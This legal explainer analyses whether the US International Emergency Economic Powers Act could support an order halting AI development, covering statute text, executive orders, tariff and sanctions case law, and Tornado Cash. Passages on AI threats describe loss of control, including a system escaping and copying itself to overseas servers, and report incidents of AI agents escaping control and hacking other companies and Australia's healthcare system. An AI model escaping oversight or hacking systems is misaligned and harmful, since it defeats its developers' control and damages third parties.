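# US emergency-power rules on American firms' technology transactions, and whether they support an order to halt AI development

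## The emergency statute and the question it raises

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 US federal law, lets the president control economic transactions involving foreign property during a declared national emergency. Its best-known use is sanctions, such as freezing a foreign government's money in American banks or forbidding Americans to trade with a named group. Since 2019 presidents have also used it to regulate what technology American companies buy, which Chinese firms they invest in and who may receive the data they hold.

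If a president can use an emergency law to tell an American company whose equipment it may install, as the newer rules do, perhaps a president can also use that law to tell the company to stop building an AI system. An AI halt is an order that makes a developer stop training a system, using it internally or releasing it. Apart from a few powers that come directly from the Constitution, presidents need a statute to command private firms, so the argument depends on what the emergency law permits.

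### From threat to penalty

Under the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter, the president must first identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad and endangers the country's security, its economy or its foreign policy. The president must then declare a national emergency over that threat. The president may use IEEPA's powers only to deal with the declared threat, and a new threat requires a new declaration.

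A companion law, the National Emergencies Act of 1976, governs the declaration itself. According to *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), a report for Congress's research service, the president must send the proclamation to Congress immediately, publish it in the Federal Register (the government's official gazette) and specify which laws he or she intends to use. Under IEEPA, the president does not need Congress's agreement but must also consult it beforehand "in every possible instance", send it a report explaining the threat and the chosen measures, and report again at least every six months.

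The public usually sees an executive order, which is a signed direction from the president to government departments. The order normally declares the emergency or cites an existing one, outlines the prohibition and delegates the detail to a department, which writes regulations that bind private parties. Treasury runs most sanctions this way. For the newer rules on American firms, the Commerce Department reviews technology purchases, Treasury polices outbound investment and the Justice Department handles the rules on bulk data. The regulations may also define the statute's terms, and those definitions can matter a great deal.

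Many such regulations ban a whole class of transactions and then license some of them. The House Committee on International Relations' *Trading with the Enemy Act* (1977), the report that accompanied the IEEPA bill, describes an example under the older law. Treasury regulations banned all transactions with China except under licence. In May 1971 the department licensed most future ones, which in effect lifted the trade embargo, though older Chinese assets stayed frozen and the ban itself remained in the regulations. An AI halt could likewise combine a general ban with licences for developers who met the government's conditions.

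It is unlawful to violate a rule or order, to attempt or conspire to do so, or to cause a violation. The civil penalty in the U.S. Code is $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater (agencies adjust the dollar figure for inflation). A willful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The civil formula suits a bank that moved money for a sanctioned client better than it suits a training run, because a company that trains a model on its own machines has not obviously made a "transaction" with a price. Since $250,000 is also small next to the cost of a large run, the prison term would probably be the main deterrent for a big AI developer. A company that obeyed an order would have some legal protection, because compliance discharges the obligations it prevents the company from meeting, and no court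 can hold the company liable for what it did in good faith under the order.

An emergency ends when the president ends it, when the president fails to renew it at its yearly anniversary, or when Congress passes a joint resolution. The 1976 Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. The Supreme Court held such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, and two years later Congress switched to joint resolutions, which the president can veto. As of January 2024, no emergency under the Act had ended without the president's assent. In 1977 the House Committee on International Relations called emergencies "rare and brief" by nature. But in an update, Casey and colleagues counted 77 emergencies invoking IEEPA by 1 September 2025, with 46 still in effect, including the first, declared in 1979 during the Iranian hostage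 crisis.

### What the president may control

Most of the president's power under IEEPA comes from one long clause, section 1702(a)(1)(B), which breaks into three parts.

| Part of the clause | What it contains | Applied to an order to stop a training run |
|---|---|---|
| The nine verbs: what the president may do | Investigate; block while an investigation is pending; regulate; direct; compel; nullify; void; prevent; prohibit | "Prohibit" |
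| The acts: the conduct that the verbs govern | Acquiring, holding, withholding, using, transferring, withdrawing or transporting property; importing or exporting it; dealing in it; exercising rights over it; transactions involving it | "Use" of chips, data or a model |
| The object: the property concerned | Property in which a foreign country or a foreign national has "any interest" | In dispute |

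The verbs range from mild to severe. Congress added the power to block during an investigation in 2001, so a president can now freeze an asset before finishing the inquiry. "Direct" and "compel" cover orders to do something as well as orders to stop. The acts go well beyond buying and selling. They include "use", and a company uses its chips when it trains a model. So neither the verbs nor the acts are much of an obstacle to an AI halt, and a president who could satisfy the third part would have the statutory language to order one.

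The third part is difficult because it limits the clause to property with a foreign interest in it, and what counts as an interest is itself a large question. A closing phrase adds that the person or the property must be subject to US jurisdiction, which an American developer plainly is. The clause does not require the regulated person to be foreign. For example, if a sanctioned government kept gold in a New York vault, an order freezing the gold would bind the American company that ran the vault.

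IEEPA also lets the president require any person to supply, under oath, full information about a covered transaction before, during or after it. This might support a reporting duty for AI developers more easily than a halt, although the duty too has to relate to foreign property or to enforcing the main power. IEEPA might let the government stop an American company from using its model, but it would not let the government take the model, because the president may confiscate property only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only from foreigners who took part. According to Casey and colleagues, the confiscation power has apparently been used only once, against Iraqi government assets in 2003.

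Since 1988 the president has also had no power under IEEPA over the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format, apart from items under certain export controls. A developer could argue that this exemption covers model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) or a model's outputs. The statute's list of examples includes films, compact disks and news wire feeds, but not weights or outputs.

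### The bank holiday and the reform of 1977

IEEPA grew out of the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress passed in 1917 after the country entered the First World War. Section 5(b) of that Act let the president regulate foreign exchange, gold exports and transfers of credit, except credits related solely to transactions within the United States.

The exclusion lasted until March 1933. That month, in his first act as president, Franklin Roosevelt cited section 5(b) to close every bank in the country for four days and stop the hoarding of gold. The country was at peace and most of the suspended transactions were domestic, so Casey and colleagues call his authority "dubious". The outgoing attorney general had already warned President Hoover that such an order would have only a "shoe string" of legal support. Three days after the proclamation, Congress approved the closure and amended section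 5(b) to cover any national emergency a president declared and to remove the exclusion of domestic transactions. The House debated the bill for 38 minutes without copies of it.

Roosevelt went further in August 1941, when he had the Federal Reserve Board restrict consumer credit to fight inflation. Section 5(b) covered banking institutions, which the government took to include shops that sold durable goods on credit. The House Committee on International Relations later thought this exceeded the statute too, but Congress had again ratified it. Other presidents relied on emergencies that were long past. In 1968, Lyndon Johnson limited American companies' direct investment abroad under an emergency that Harry Truman had declared over Korea in 1950.

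By 1977, section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act had become what the House International Relations Committee called "essentially an unlimited grant of authority" over both the domestic and the international economy. That December, Congress enacted Public Law 95-223, which limited the Act to declared wars and created the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for emergencies short of war.

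The committee wrote that the bill left out authority "to regulate purely domestic transactions or to respond to purely domestic circumstances". In its section-by-section account, it listed the regulation of purely domestic transactions among the powers that the president would have only in wartime, along with taking title to foreign property, regulating gold and seizing records. A note gave two examples of such transactions, the hoarding of gold by US citizens and the extension of consumer credit by US businesses. Casey and colleagues quote a similar statement from the Senate committee's report.

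This argument against an AI halt looks strong, but its strength depends on how Congress wrote the limit into the law. The phrase "purely domestic" does not appear in IEEPA. The limit comes from changes to the wartime section 5(b), which is still in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title. The banking clause in section 5(b) covers the hoarding of gold and payments through any bank, with no foreign link required. IEEPA's banking clause omits gold and covers payments only "to the extent that" they involve a foreign interest. Those changes removed the authority that Roosevelt used in 1933 and 1941. Congress kept the property clause almost word for word. That clause already required a foreign interest, and Congress did not tighten that loose requirement.

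The banking clause would not allow a president to close every bank today, but an order to halt AI development would not rely on that clause. Another reason for caution about the House report is that it describes the bill as it left committee, while judges start from the text Congress enacted.

### Training, internal use and release

An AI halt could fall at different points in a system's life, and the foreign links at each point are different.

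To train an AI model, a developer processes data on large numbers of chips, often for weeks or months. An order to stop training would forbid a company from using machines it owns or rents. Training can take place entirely inside the United States with no foreign customer, though the chips may have come from abroad and foreigners may hold shares in the company.

A halt on internal use would apply to the company's own staff, who may run a finished or half-finished model to write software, do research or test the model itself. Such use is about as domestic as training, since it involves no sale and nothing has to cross a border. Some of the staff may be foreign nationals, however, which gives the government a possible foreign link.

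Release makes the system available to others, either as an online service or as a download of the weights. Foreign links are hard to avoid at this stage, because a service open to the world will have foreign customers. An order to stop serving customers in a hostile country would look much like an ordinary sanction, unlike an order to stop serving customers in the United States.

A precedent for one of these orders may therefore be poor evidence for another. For example, a president who can keep a model away from foreign users may not have the power to stop the training run that would produce the next one.

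### A narrow reading and a broad one

On the narrow reading, IEEPA covers only a firm's foreign dealings. The president could block a purchase from a foreign supplier, a sale to a foreign customer, a transfer of data abroad or a foreign investor's stake, but the company could keep training a model on its own chips in an American data centre.

The 1977 committee reports support this reading. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, also supports it to a degree. The Court described the nine verbs as actions for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", which accepts control over American companies but ties it to their foreign business. However, the Court said this in passing while deciding a different question, and a government lawyer would reply that every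 large AI developer engages in foreign commerce.

On the broad reading, any foreign link opens the whole firm to regulation. The president may prohibit any use of property in which a foreigner has "any interest", a phrase that sets no minimum, and a foreign shareholder, lender or customer has an interest in some of the company's property. Andreas Lowenfeld, a law professor, read the old Act in nearly this way when he testified to the House Committee on International Relations in 1977. He said the president's power was virtually unlimited, provided there was "at least some foreign connection in the property or transaction affected". Since the property clause survived the reform, his description may fit IEEPA too. According to the summary of *Regan v. Wald*, a 1984 case on Cuba, in the U.S. Reports, IEEPA grants "essentially the same authorities" as section 5(b). The Justice Department also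 said in June 1980 that nobody should read unstated limits into the clause. Neither source settles much, because court staff write the summaries, which have no legal force, and the department was describing the power of its own branch of government.

A better argument for the broad reading comes from the text. The banking clause covers payments only "to the extent that" they involve a foreign interest, but Congress put no such words in the property clause. One could infer that a small foreign interest in a piece of property is enough to bring all of it under the statute.

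The broad reading excludes very little, because almost every large American company has a foreign shareholder or a foreign customer. If that were enough, there would be few of the "purely domestic" transactions that both committees thought they had excluded, and a president could restore the consumer credit controls of 1941 by citing one foreign investor in a department store. The narrow reading also has a weakness, because the term "foreign-facing" is not in the statute either. The clause depends on who has an interest in the property, not on whether the deal is foreign-facing, so a president could plausibly forbid a sale between two Americans if a foreigner owned part of the property.

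The clause may allow a partial restriction, because it applies to particular property. For example, a president might be able to bar a developer from running a cluster of chips that a foreign company owns, but the developer could still train on its own machines. The rules that Commerce, Treasury and Justice have written since 2019 are useful evidence of how they read the clause, because each department had to choose which foreign connection would bring a transaction under its rules. A department that was sure of the broad reading would have had less need to choose carefully, though departments also narrow their rules for policy reasons.

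## The threat must come largely from abroad

IEEPA requires a foreign threat as well as a foreign interest in the property. The threat's source must lie "in whole or substantial part outside the United States", and the president may use the powers only to "deal with" that threat, not "for any other purpose". To halt AI development under IEEPA, a president would therefore have to identify a danger from abroad and explain how stopping an American company addresses it.

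The statute does not define how large a "substantial part" is, though the phrase leaves room for some domestic causes. It also does not require any agency to investigate before the president acts. Several ordinary tariff statutes do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for the President to Impose Tariffs* (2025). When President Trump declared an emergency over foreign technology in 2019, he gave the Director of National Intelligence 40 days after the declaration to produce a first assessment of the threat. Drafters of an order therefore have a lot of freedom in describing the danger.

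### Three descriptions of a foreign threat

Trump's 2019 order was Executive Order 13873, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (White House, 2019). It is the basis of the Commerce Department's reviews of technology purchases, known as the ICTS program. President Biden signed the other two. Order 14105, *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (White House, 2023), led to the outbound investment rule, and Order 14117, *Preventing Access to Americans' Bulk Sensitive Personal Data* (White House, 2024), led to the bulk data rule.

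| Order | Foreign actor | What the president expects the actor to do | How Americans add to the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13873 | "Foreign adversaries": foreign governments or private persons whose conduct seriously harms US security | Exploit weak points in equipment and services for espionage, sabotage and other cyber operations | They buy or use technology from suppliers under the adversary's control |
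| 14105 | Countries of concern | Advance in chips, quantum technology and AI, and use the results for weapons, code-breaking and surveillance | They invest in those countries' technology companies and bring expertise and contacts |
| 14117 | Countries of concern | Obtain Americans' personal data, then use it to blackmail officials, intimidate critics and improve AI systems | They sell the data, or give access to vendors, employees and investors |

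Order 13873 names no country and leaves the Commerce Department to identify foreign adversaries. For outbound investment, the White House (2024) named China as the country of concern. The bulk data rule covers China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, according to TechRadar's *US government says companies are no longer allowed to send bulk data*.

Order 14105 is unusual because it treats a rival's progress as the threat. Biden found that "advancement by countries of concern" in sensitive technologies endangered the United States, and that certain American investments "risk exacerbating this threat". This slightly helps the argument for an AI halt, because it shows a president using IEEPA to restrict American conduct that worsens a foreign threat but is not its main cause.

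Order 13873 comes closer to treating American conduct as the threat itself. Trump found that "unrestricted acquisition or use in the United States" of technology from adversary-linked suppliers increases the adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses, and "thereby constitutes" the threat. Biden repeated the statutory phrase about a source outside the United States in both of his orders, but Trump left it out of this one. The omission probably makes little legal difference, since the purchases are dangerous only because of the foreign adversary behind the supplier.

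In Order 14117, Biden made a new finding about data and expanded the 2019 emergency to cover it, rather than declaring a new emergency. A later president could try to add an AI danger to the same emergency, but would still have to find that the danger has a foreign source.

All three orders respond to deliberate acts by a person or government abroad, without which there would be no emergency to declare. A useful test for the dangers people associate with AI is whether they also depend on such acts.

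### How far the courts look

Judges rarely question a president's declaration of an emergency. The Congressional Research Service quotes a federal appeals court that said judges owe "unique deference" to the executive's finding of an unusual and extraordinary threat. It also quotes a trial court that said, in a challenge to an emergency over foreign access to American goods and technology, that it "cannot question" the president's political decision. An emergency over foreign theft of AI would look very similar to that one.

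Benn Steil, an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *What is an "International Emergency," and Who Gets to Decide?* that if courts have no role in deciding whether an emergency exists, anything can be one. He points out that Trump declared an emergency over fentanyl from Canada even though the northern border accounted for less than 0.1% of US fentanyl seizures between 2022 and 2024.

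His worry is reasonable, but courts may not defer to the president on every word of the statute. The judges quoted above were discussing whether a threat was "unusual and extraordinary", which is a matter of degree and politics. Where a threat comes from is closer to an ordinary question of fact. A challenger could also argue that if no court enforces the statute's conditions, Congress has given the president lawmaking power without a usable standard, which the Constitution forbids.

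Courts are more willing to review what the president does after declaring an emergency than the declaration itself. In 1975 an appeals court upheld President Nixon's temporary 10% import surcharge under section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act. The court said judges would not normally review the "essentially political questions" around a declaration but would "not hesitate" to review the measures that followed. A measure had to bear "a reasonable relation" to the particular emergency. Nixon's surcharge did, because the emergency concerned the balance of payments, which an import surcharge directly affects.

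The most important test of IEEPA's "deal with" condition was a case about tariffs imposed over opioid trafficking. In February 2025 Trump found that Canada, Mexico and China had failed to stop opioid traffickers, and he imposed tariffs of 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10% on goods from China. Twelve states sued, and on 28 May 2025 three judges of the U.S. Court of International Trade ruled for them in *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump*. The judges treated the foreign source, the unusual character of the threat, the emergency declaration and the "deal with" requirement as four separate conditions (Mondaq, *V.O.S. Selections v. U.S.*).

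The drug tariffs failed the last of these. The government argued that the tariffs dealt with trafficking by pressuring the three countries to act against it. The court replied that a measure must have a direct link to the problem it deals with, as a dam deals with a flood by holding back water. A tariff on lawful goods does not intercept drugs. The court reasoned that if pressure on someone else were enough, a president could justify almost any measure. It added that it was not deciding whether the tariffs were wise or effective.

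The weakness in this reasoning is that sanctions commonly work by applying pressure. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which arose from the Iranian hostage crisis, the Supreme Court described frozen Iranian assets as a "bargaining chip". The trade court's rule has to distinguish a freeze on the hostile government's own money from a tariff on unrelated goods, and it is not obvious where that line falls.

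No higher court's judgment rests on the trade court's reading of "deal with". In August 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, in *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* (2025), upheld the ruling against the tariffs by seven votes to four, but on the ground that the power to "regulate" imports did not authorise them. It therefore did not need to decide whether the drug tariffs dealt with the threat. Nor did the Supreme Court, which later held that IEEPA authorises no tariffs.

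The U.S. Court of International Trade's May opinion could still matter for AI. The court later explained that the opinion had not decided whether IEEPA authorises tariffs at all. Its holding on the drug tariffs concerned the link between the measure and the threat, and a developer could object to a halt on the same ground. However, a developer would probably sue in a federal district court, where the judge could draw on the trade court's reasoning but would not have to follow it.

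### Four dangers from AI

Suppose a president feared that a foreign state would steal the weights of an American model. The source of the threat is plainly abroad, and the president's finding could take its language about industrial espionage from Order 13873. The right remedy is less clear. Better security would address the threat, and so would keeping the foreign state's agents away from the system. A training halt would prevent the theft of future models by keeping them from being built, and the government might defend a temporary halt by showing that no developer could protect its next system. But a halt would not protect the finished weights already on the company's servers.

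Misuse by foreign customers also has a substantial foreign source, even though the tool is American. For example, someone abroad might decide to launch a cyberattack on an American hospital, and the developer's service would make the attack easier. Order 14105 is a fair precedent for treating a threat as foreign when American firms contribute to it in this way. The obvious remedy is to cut off the foreign customers. An order to stop serving Americans, or to stop training, would need further explanation, such as evidence that foreign users could always get around the cutoff.

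Presidents have already declared the danger of a race with a foreign rival. Order 14105 mentions AI, and the White House restated the threat and its foreign source in an August 2025 notice. But a halt at American companies would ordinarily help the rival catch up. A president could say that the rival advances by copying American work, or that a pause would persuade the rival to pause too. The copying argument depends on evidence, and the second argument relies on leverage, which the trade court rejected in the drug case.

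Loss of control is different because it could happen without a foreign thief, customer or rival. The fear is that a system built and run in the United States starts acting against its developer's wishes and nobody can stop it. A halt on training would address this danger very directly, but the danger appears to come from an American data centre.

The best argument that the threat comes largely from abroad depends on defining it broadly. The president could declare an emergency over loss of control of advanced AI, wherever it is built. Since Chinese companies also build advanced systems, a substantial part of that threat comes from abroad. The statute then lets the president deal with the threat, and does not expressly confine him to the foreign part of it. Stopping an American training run would remove part of the threat. The president could add that foreign competition pushes American developers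 to take risks, or that an escaped system might copy itself to servers overseas and attack from there. Because judges rarely question emergency declarations, this argument might survive the first stage of a lawsuit.

The objection is that the American run would be just as dangerous if no foreign laboratory existed. Many domestic hazards, such as bank failures, also occur in other countries. A president who could combine American bank failures with foreign ones to claim a threat from abroad would have the domestic emergency power that Congress meant to take away in 1977. Foreign competition may explain why a developer is in a hurry, but it does not make the developer's system foreign. The overseas servers become involved only after the system has escaped from an American one.

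Harm to another country does not meet this requirement if the threat comes from the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont said in December 2026 that an OpenAI agent had hacked into Australia's healthcare system, according to the Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. If so, the hack might damage US foreign policy, which IEEPA protects, but the threat would still have come from a company in the United States.

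The objection seems stronger than the argument it answers. A judge who did not want to question the emergency declaration could also rule against the order on the ground that the statute allows these powers to be used only to "deal with" the declared threat. The foreign laboratories would make this emergency international, but a halt at an American company does nothing about them.

A president who mainly feared losing control of AI might avoid the problem by declaring an emergency over theft or foreign misuse instead. This is risky because the powers may not be used for "any other purpose" than dealing with the declared emergency. In an early suit against the tariffs on Chinese goods, the challenger cited "other presidential statements" as evidence that the drug emergency was not the real reason for the tariffs. If the president had repeatedly warned the public about losing control of AI,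 a developer could cite those warnings in the same way.

### Senator Sanders's declaration

On 2 December 2026 Sanders told the Senate that "AI is a national emergency" and demanded that Congress act immediately. He warned about jobs, privacy, children and democracy, and above all about losing control of the technology. The speech came after the AI company Anthropic announced that it was halting development of its most advanced models over the same fear of losing control, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

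Bernie Sanders's declaration that AI is a national emergency has no legal effect. Only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*), and the Senate held no vote after the speech. A president could declare an emergency in Sanders's words, because the Act does not require a foreign threat. But IEEPA, one of 117 emergency statutes under the Act by the count of Casey and colleagues, requires the threat to come largely from abroad. Sanders's words would not meet that condition, because he mostly blamed American companies and their owners.

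He was asking for a new law, and in September had announced a bill with Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas. It would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence" and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

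The bill's definition of artificial superintelligence is broader than the name suggests. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), it covers a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, as well as a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. An individual who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, the same maximum as under IEEPA, and a company would face a "corporate death penalty".

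The bill would therefore explicitly authorise an AI halt, at the training stage as well as at release. It would not need a foreign threat, because the Constitution lets Congress regulate domestic commerce. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, supports the bill by citing incidents in which systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped control and hacked other companies. Those incidents are good reasons for a domestic safety law, but they would be awkward evidence for an emergency that must come largely from abroad.

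As of early December 2026, the bill had not advanced since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. It would still need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

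## When a foreigner has an interest in property

Even in a valid emergency, a president's order must concern property in which a foreigner has "any interest", and the broad reading depends on how little counts as an interest. The statute defines neither "property" nor "interest", but the Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), has long defined both in its regulations.

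### How the Treasury defines the words

The terrorism sanctions rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) define an interest in property as "an interest of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". The cyber sanctions rules use the same words. The definition is circular, but it does establish that the interest need not be large or formal, and that the foreigner need not hold it in his own name.

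The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) defines property with a list of dozens of items that ends with "services of any nature whatsoever, contracts of any nature whatsoever" and any other property, tangible or intangible. The definition also covers interests that are "present, future or contingent". For example, a foreigner has a present interest in a warehouse he owns today, a future interest in one he will inherit when a relative dies, and a contingent interest in one he will receive only if a borrower defaults. His interest is indirect if a friend holds the title on his behalf. OFAC's *Foreign Assets Control Regulations for Importers and Exporters* (2012), a brochure for traders, describes property as "anything of value".

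OFAC mostly applies these broad definitions to people and governments that an executive order has blocked, meaning that Americans may not deal in their property without a licence. A Canadian pension fund's stake in an American company has no consequences under these rules, because no order blocks the fund. OFAC has therefore had little reason to define the words narrowly. An order to halt AI development would probably rely on the interests of ordinary foreign shareholders, suppliers and customers, whom nobody accuses of wrongdoing. The statute does not require the foreigner to be hostile, but the leading cases on American organisations involved alleged links to terrorists.

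### Two American charities

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush declared an emergency and authorised the Treasury to freeze the assets of groups that supported terrorism. That December the Treasury froze the assets of two charities incorporated in the United States. Both sued, arguing that no foreigner had the kind of interest in their money that IEEPA requires.

Global Relief Foundation was an Illinois corporation that worked in about 25 places abroad, including Afghanistan and Syria. It argued that no foreigner could have an interest in its bank accounts, because an American corporation is an American citizen and the corporation itself owns the accounts.

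The federal appeals court in Chicago accepted most of this but rejected the conclusion. In *Global Relief Foundation, Inc. v. Paul H. O'Neill* (2002), Judge Easterbrook agreed that neither foreign directors (the charity had two, on a board of three) nor foreign shareholders change a company's citizenship. But he thought the charity was wrong to assume that "interest" meant legal title. The relevant interest was the beneficial one, which belongs to whoever benefits from the property, because Congress designed the statute to control assets that enemies could use. He imagined Osama bin Laden putting his fortune into an Illinois trust, with an American bank as trustee and instructions to make the money available for al Qaeda's weapons. He reasoned that the president could still reach the money even though the bank held legal title, and that al Qaeda could set up the same arrangement with a Delaware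 company. The court therefore had to look at "how assets could be controlled and used". Global Relief's funds were covered by the statute because the charity spent them abroad for the benefit of non-citizens.

The charity also relied on *Dames & Moore*, the Iranian hostage case, in which the Supreme Court said that Americans' claims against Iran were not in themselves transactions involving Iranian property. Easterbrook replied that this was because the claims would produce money for use in the United States, not because Americans owned them. He was confident that the Court would have treated the claims differently if Iran had controlled them. This reasoning could help an American company whose property mainly benefits people in the United States.

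Although its reasoning was broader, the court held only that Global Relief's American charter did not by itself defeat the freeze. It did not decide whether Global Relief had supported terrorism, and Easterbrook wrote that a foreign beneficial interest "does not automatically make the funds subject to freeze". Judge Cudahy, who agreed with the result, warned that the concept of an interest could be "tenuous" in some cases and should be applied carefully.

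The Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity that called itself the largest Muslim charity in the United States, made a different argument. The Treasury had found that it raised money for Hamas, a Palestinian organisation that the United States had designated as terrorist. Holy Land argued that IEEPA allowed a freeze only where the foreigner had a legally enforceable interest, so Hamas would have needed a right to the charity's money that a court would uphold.

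Judge Sentelle (2003), writing for the appeals court in Washington in *Holy Land Foundation for Relief and Development v. John D. Ashcroft*, said that the words "any interest" put no limit on the scope of the interest, and that Congress had explicitly authorised the Treasury to define the term. He called Easterbrook's reasoning "unassailable". His evidence that Hamas had an interest in the charity's assets was that Holy Land operated as a fundraiser for Hamas and had received money from Hamas officials.

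Sentelle did not explain which of these facts created the interest, or which assets it covered. A fundraiser holds money to pass on, so the organisation it raises money for has something like a claim on the balance. The gifts from Hamas officials are weaker evidence, because a donor normally keeps no interest in a gift. The court seems to have treated the whole relationship as an interest in everything the charity owned. *Holy Land* is probably the best precedent for the broad reading, because it does not limit the phrase to interests that ordinary property law recognises.

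Even so, both decisions concerned organisations that the government accused of channelling money to a foreign enemy. Easterbrook's test of control and use does not obviously help a president when the only foreign interest is a small shareholding. A pension fund in Toronto that owns 0.1% of an American company cannot control or use the company's computers. Easterbrook's remark about funds spent for the benefit of non-citizens helps the government more. Taken literally, it would cover an American church that pays for wells in Kenya, though the trust example suggests he meant money already committed to foreigners.

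### When the target is American

After an appeals court upheld the freezing of the Islamic charity Holy Land's assets, the charity's lawyer, John Boyd, said the ruling raised the question of whether the government could now seize "the property of American citizens and companies" without a hearing (Los Angeles Times, *Appeals Court Upholds Freezing of Islamic Charity's Assets*). His concern matters for AI because designation, the Treasury's formal listing of a person or organisation as a sanctions target, can have nearly the same effect as a shutdown order. Bush's terrorism order covers groups that give "technological support" to terrorist acts. If terrorists had used an AI developer's model, a hostile administration might claim that the developer had given such support and freeze everything it owned.

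The government would still have to show a foreign interest. In *Holy Land*, the Treasury had to determine that Hamas had an interest in the charity's property, and it cited their long relationship. Listing an American company as a target does not in itself give any foreigner an interest in the company's data centres.

American targets can also challenge the evidence. *Limits of IEEPA's Designation Authority*, by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that a court may strike down a designation that is arbitrary or has no rational link to the declared emergency. Courts are also suspicious when an agency treats similar parties differently without explaining why. A president who designated one AI developer but not its competitors might therefore have trouble defending the decision, particularly if the company had criticised the administration. But the standard of proof is not high. The Treasury may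 rely on hearsay and classified material that the company never sees, and Sentelle held that Holy Land had no right to cross-examine witnesses.

The Fifth Amendment requires due process, which generally means notice, the unclassified reasons and a chance to answer them. The notice may come after the freeze, because an enemy with advance warning could move the money. The Treasury froze Holy Land's assets first, later gave it 31 days to respond to new evidence, and then designated it again, which the court held was enough. In *Al Haramain*, an appeals court found that the Treasury had violated an Oregon charity's right to due process by failing to give its reasons, but the charity still lost because the court considered the error harmless.

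Courts disagree about whether a freeze is also a "seizure" under the Fourth Amendment. In 2009 a federal judge in Ohio held that it was, in a case brought by the charity KindHearts. According to the Charity & Security Network, the judge found that freezing the charity's assets without notice or a means of appeal violated the Fourth and Fifth Amendments. The Treasury later settled, and agreed to remove KindHearts from its list and pay the charity's lawyers.

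Most of these protections concern proof and procedure. They could undo a careless designation, but the government can often fix the problem by explaining itself and assembling a better record, as it did with Holy Land. The lack of a foreign interest in property is harder to fix, because the government cannot meet that requirement by giving more notice.

### Software that nobody can switch off

Nobody doubted that the charities' bank accounts were property. A more recent case, about cryptocurrency, turned on the word "property" itself.

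Tornado Cash is software for hiding where cryptocurrency came from. Transfers of a cryptocurrency such as Ether appear on a public ledger, so anyone who links an account to a person can trace that person's payments. With Tornado Cash, a user might deposit 100 Ether in a shared pool, receive a password and later use it to withdraw 100 Ether to a new account. If thousands of people use the pool, an observer can't easily match withdrawals to deposits.

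The pools are "smart contracts", programs stored on the ledger that run automatically when a user sends them a transaction. At first the developers could change the pools, but in 2020 they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. At least twenty of the programs became immutable, meaning that nobody can alter, remove or close them.

The Lazarus Group, a hacking organisation linked to North Korea, used Tornado Cash to launder stolen cryptocurrency. In 2022 OFAC designated Tornado Cash as an entity and listed 53 ledger addresses, including those of the immutable pools. OFAC did not claim that North Korea owned or controlled the software. Six users sued. The trial judge deferred to OFAC's definition of property and ruled for the Treasury.

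In November 2024 the federal appeals court in New Orleans reversed that decision. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Willett (2024) concluded from dictionaries and earlier cases that property is something a person can own, and that ownership requires at least some control, typically including the right to keep other people out. Nobody could keep anyone out of the immutable pools, so the North Korean hackers could go on using them even under the sanctions.

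The Treasury replied that its definition of property included contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". Willett answered that a contract needs two parties, and a user of an immutable pool deals only with code. He considered the code a tool that people use in providing a service, rather than a service itself. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, which also makes deals automatically, but Willett pointed out that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it.

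The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash had an "interest" in the software, so its ruling does not contradict the charity cases, but it weakens one of the grounds for them. Sentelle relied on a precedent that let the Treasury choose its definition of property interests, subject only to deferential review. Willett relied on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that requires judges to find the best reading of a statute themselves instead of accepting any permissible reading from an agency. The Treasury could reply that *Loper Bright* lets Congress delegate the power to define terms, and that IEEPA expressly mentions definitions. Willett did not settle this, because he thought the pools fell outside OFAC's definition too. Sentelle also based his reading of "any interest" on the statute's plain words, so it might hold even without deference.

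*Van Loon* would not help an AI developer much if the model is on the developer's own servers. The developer can change the weights, delete them or lock other people out, so they are the kind of thing a person can own. Weights published for anyone to download are a harder case, because the developer cannot recall them. But each copy is on somebody's computer, and that person can delete it or refuse to share it, which nobody could do with a Tornado Cash pool. An AI system that ran on a decentralised network and that nobody could stop would be closer to a Tornado Cash pool. The president's property power might not cover that software, although it could still cover the computers running it if a foreigner had an interest in them. Willett accepted that leaving uncontrollable technology outside the sanctions power had "real-world downsides", but he thought Congress would have to fix this.

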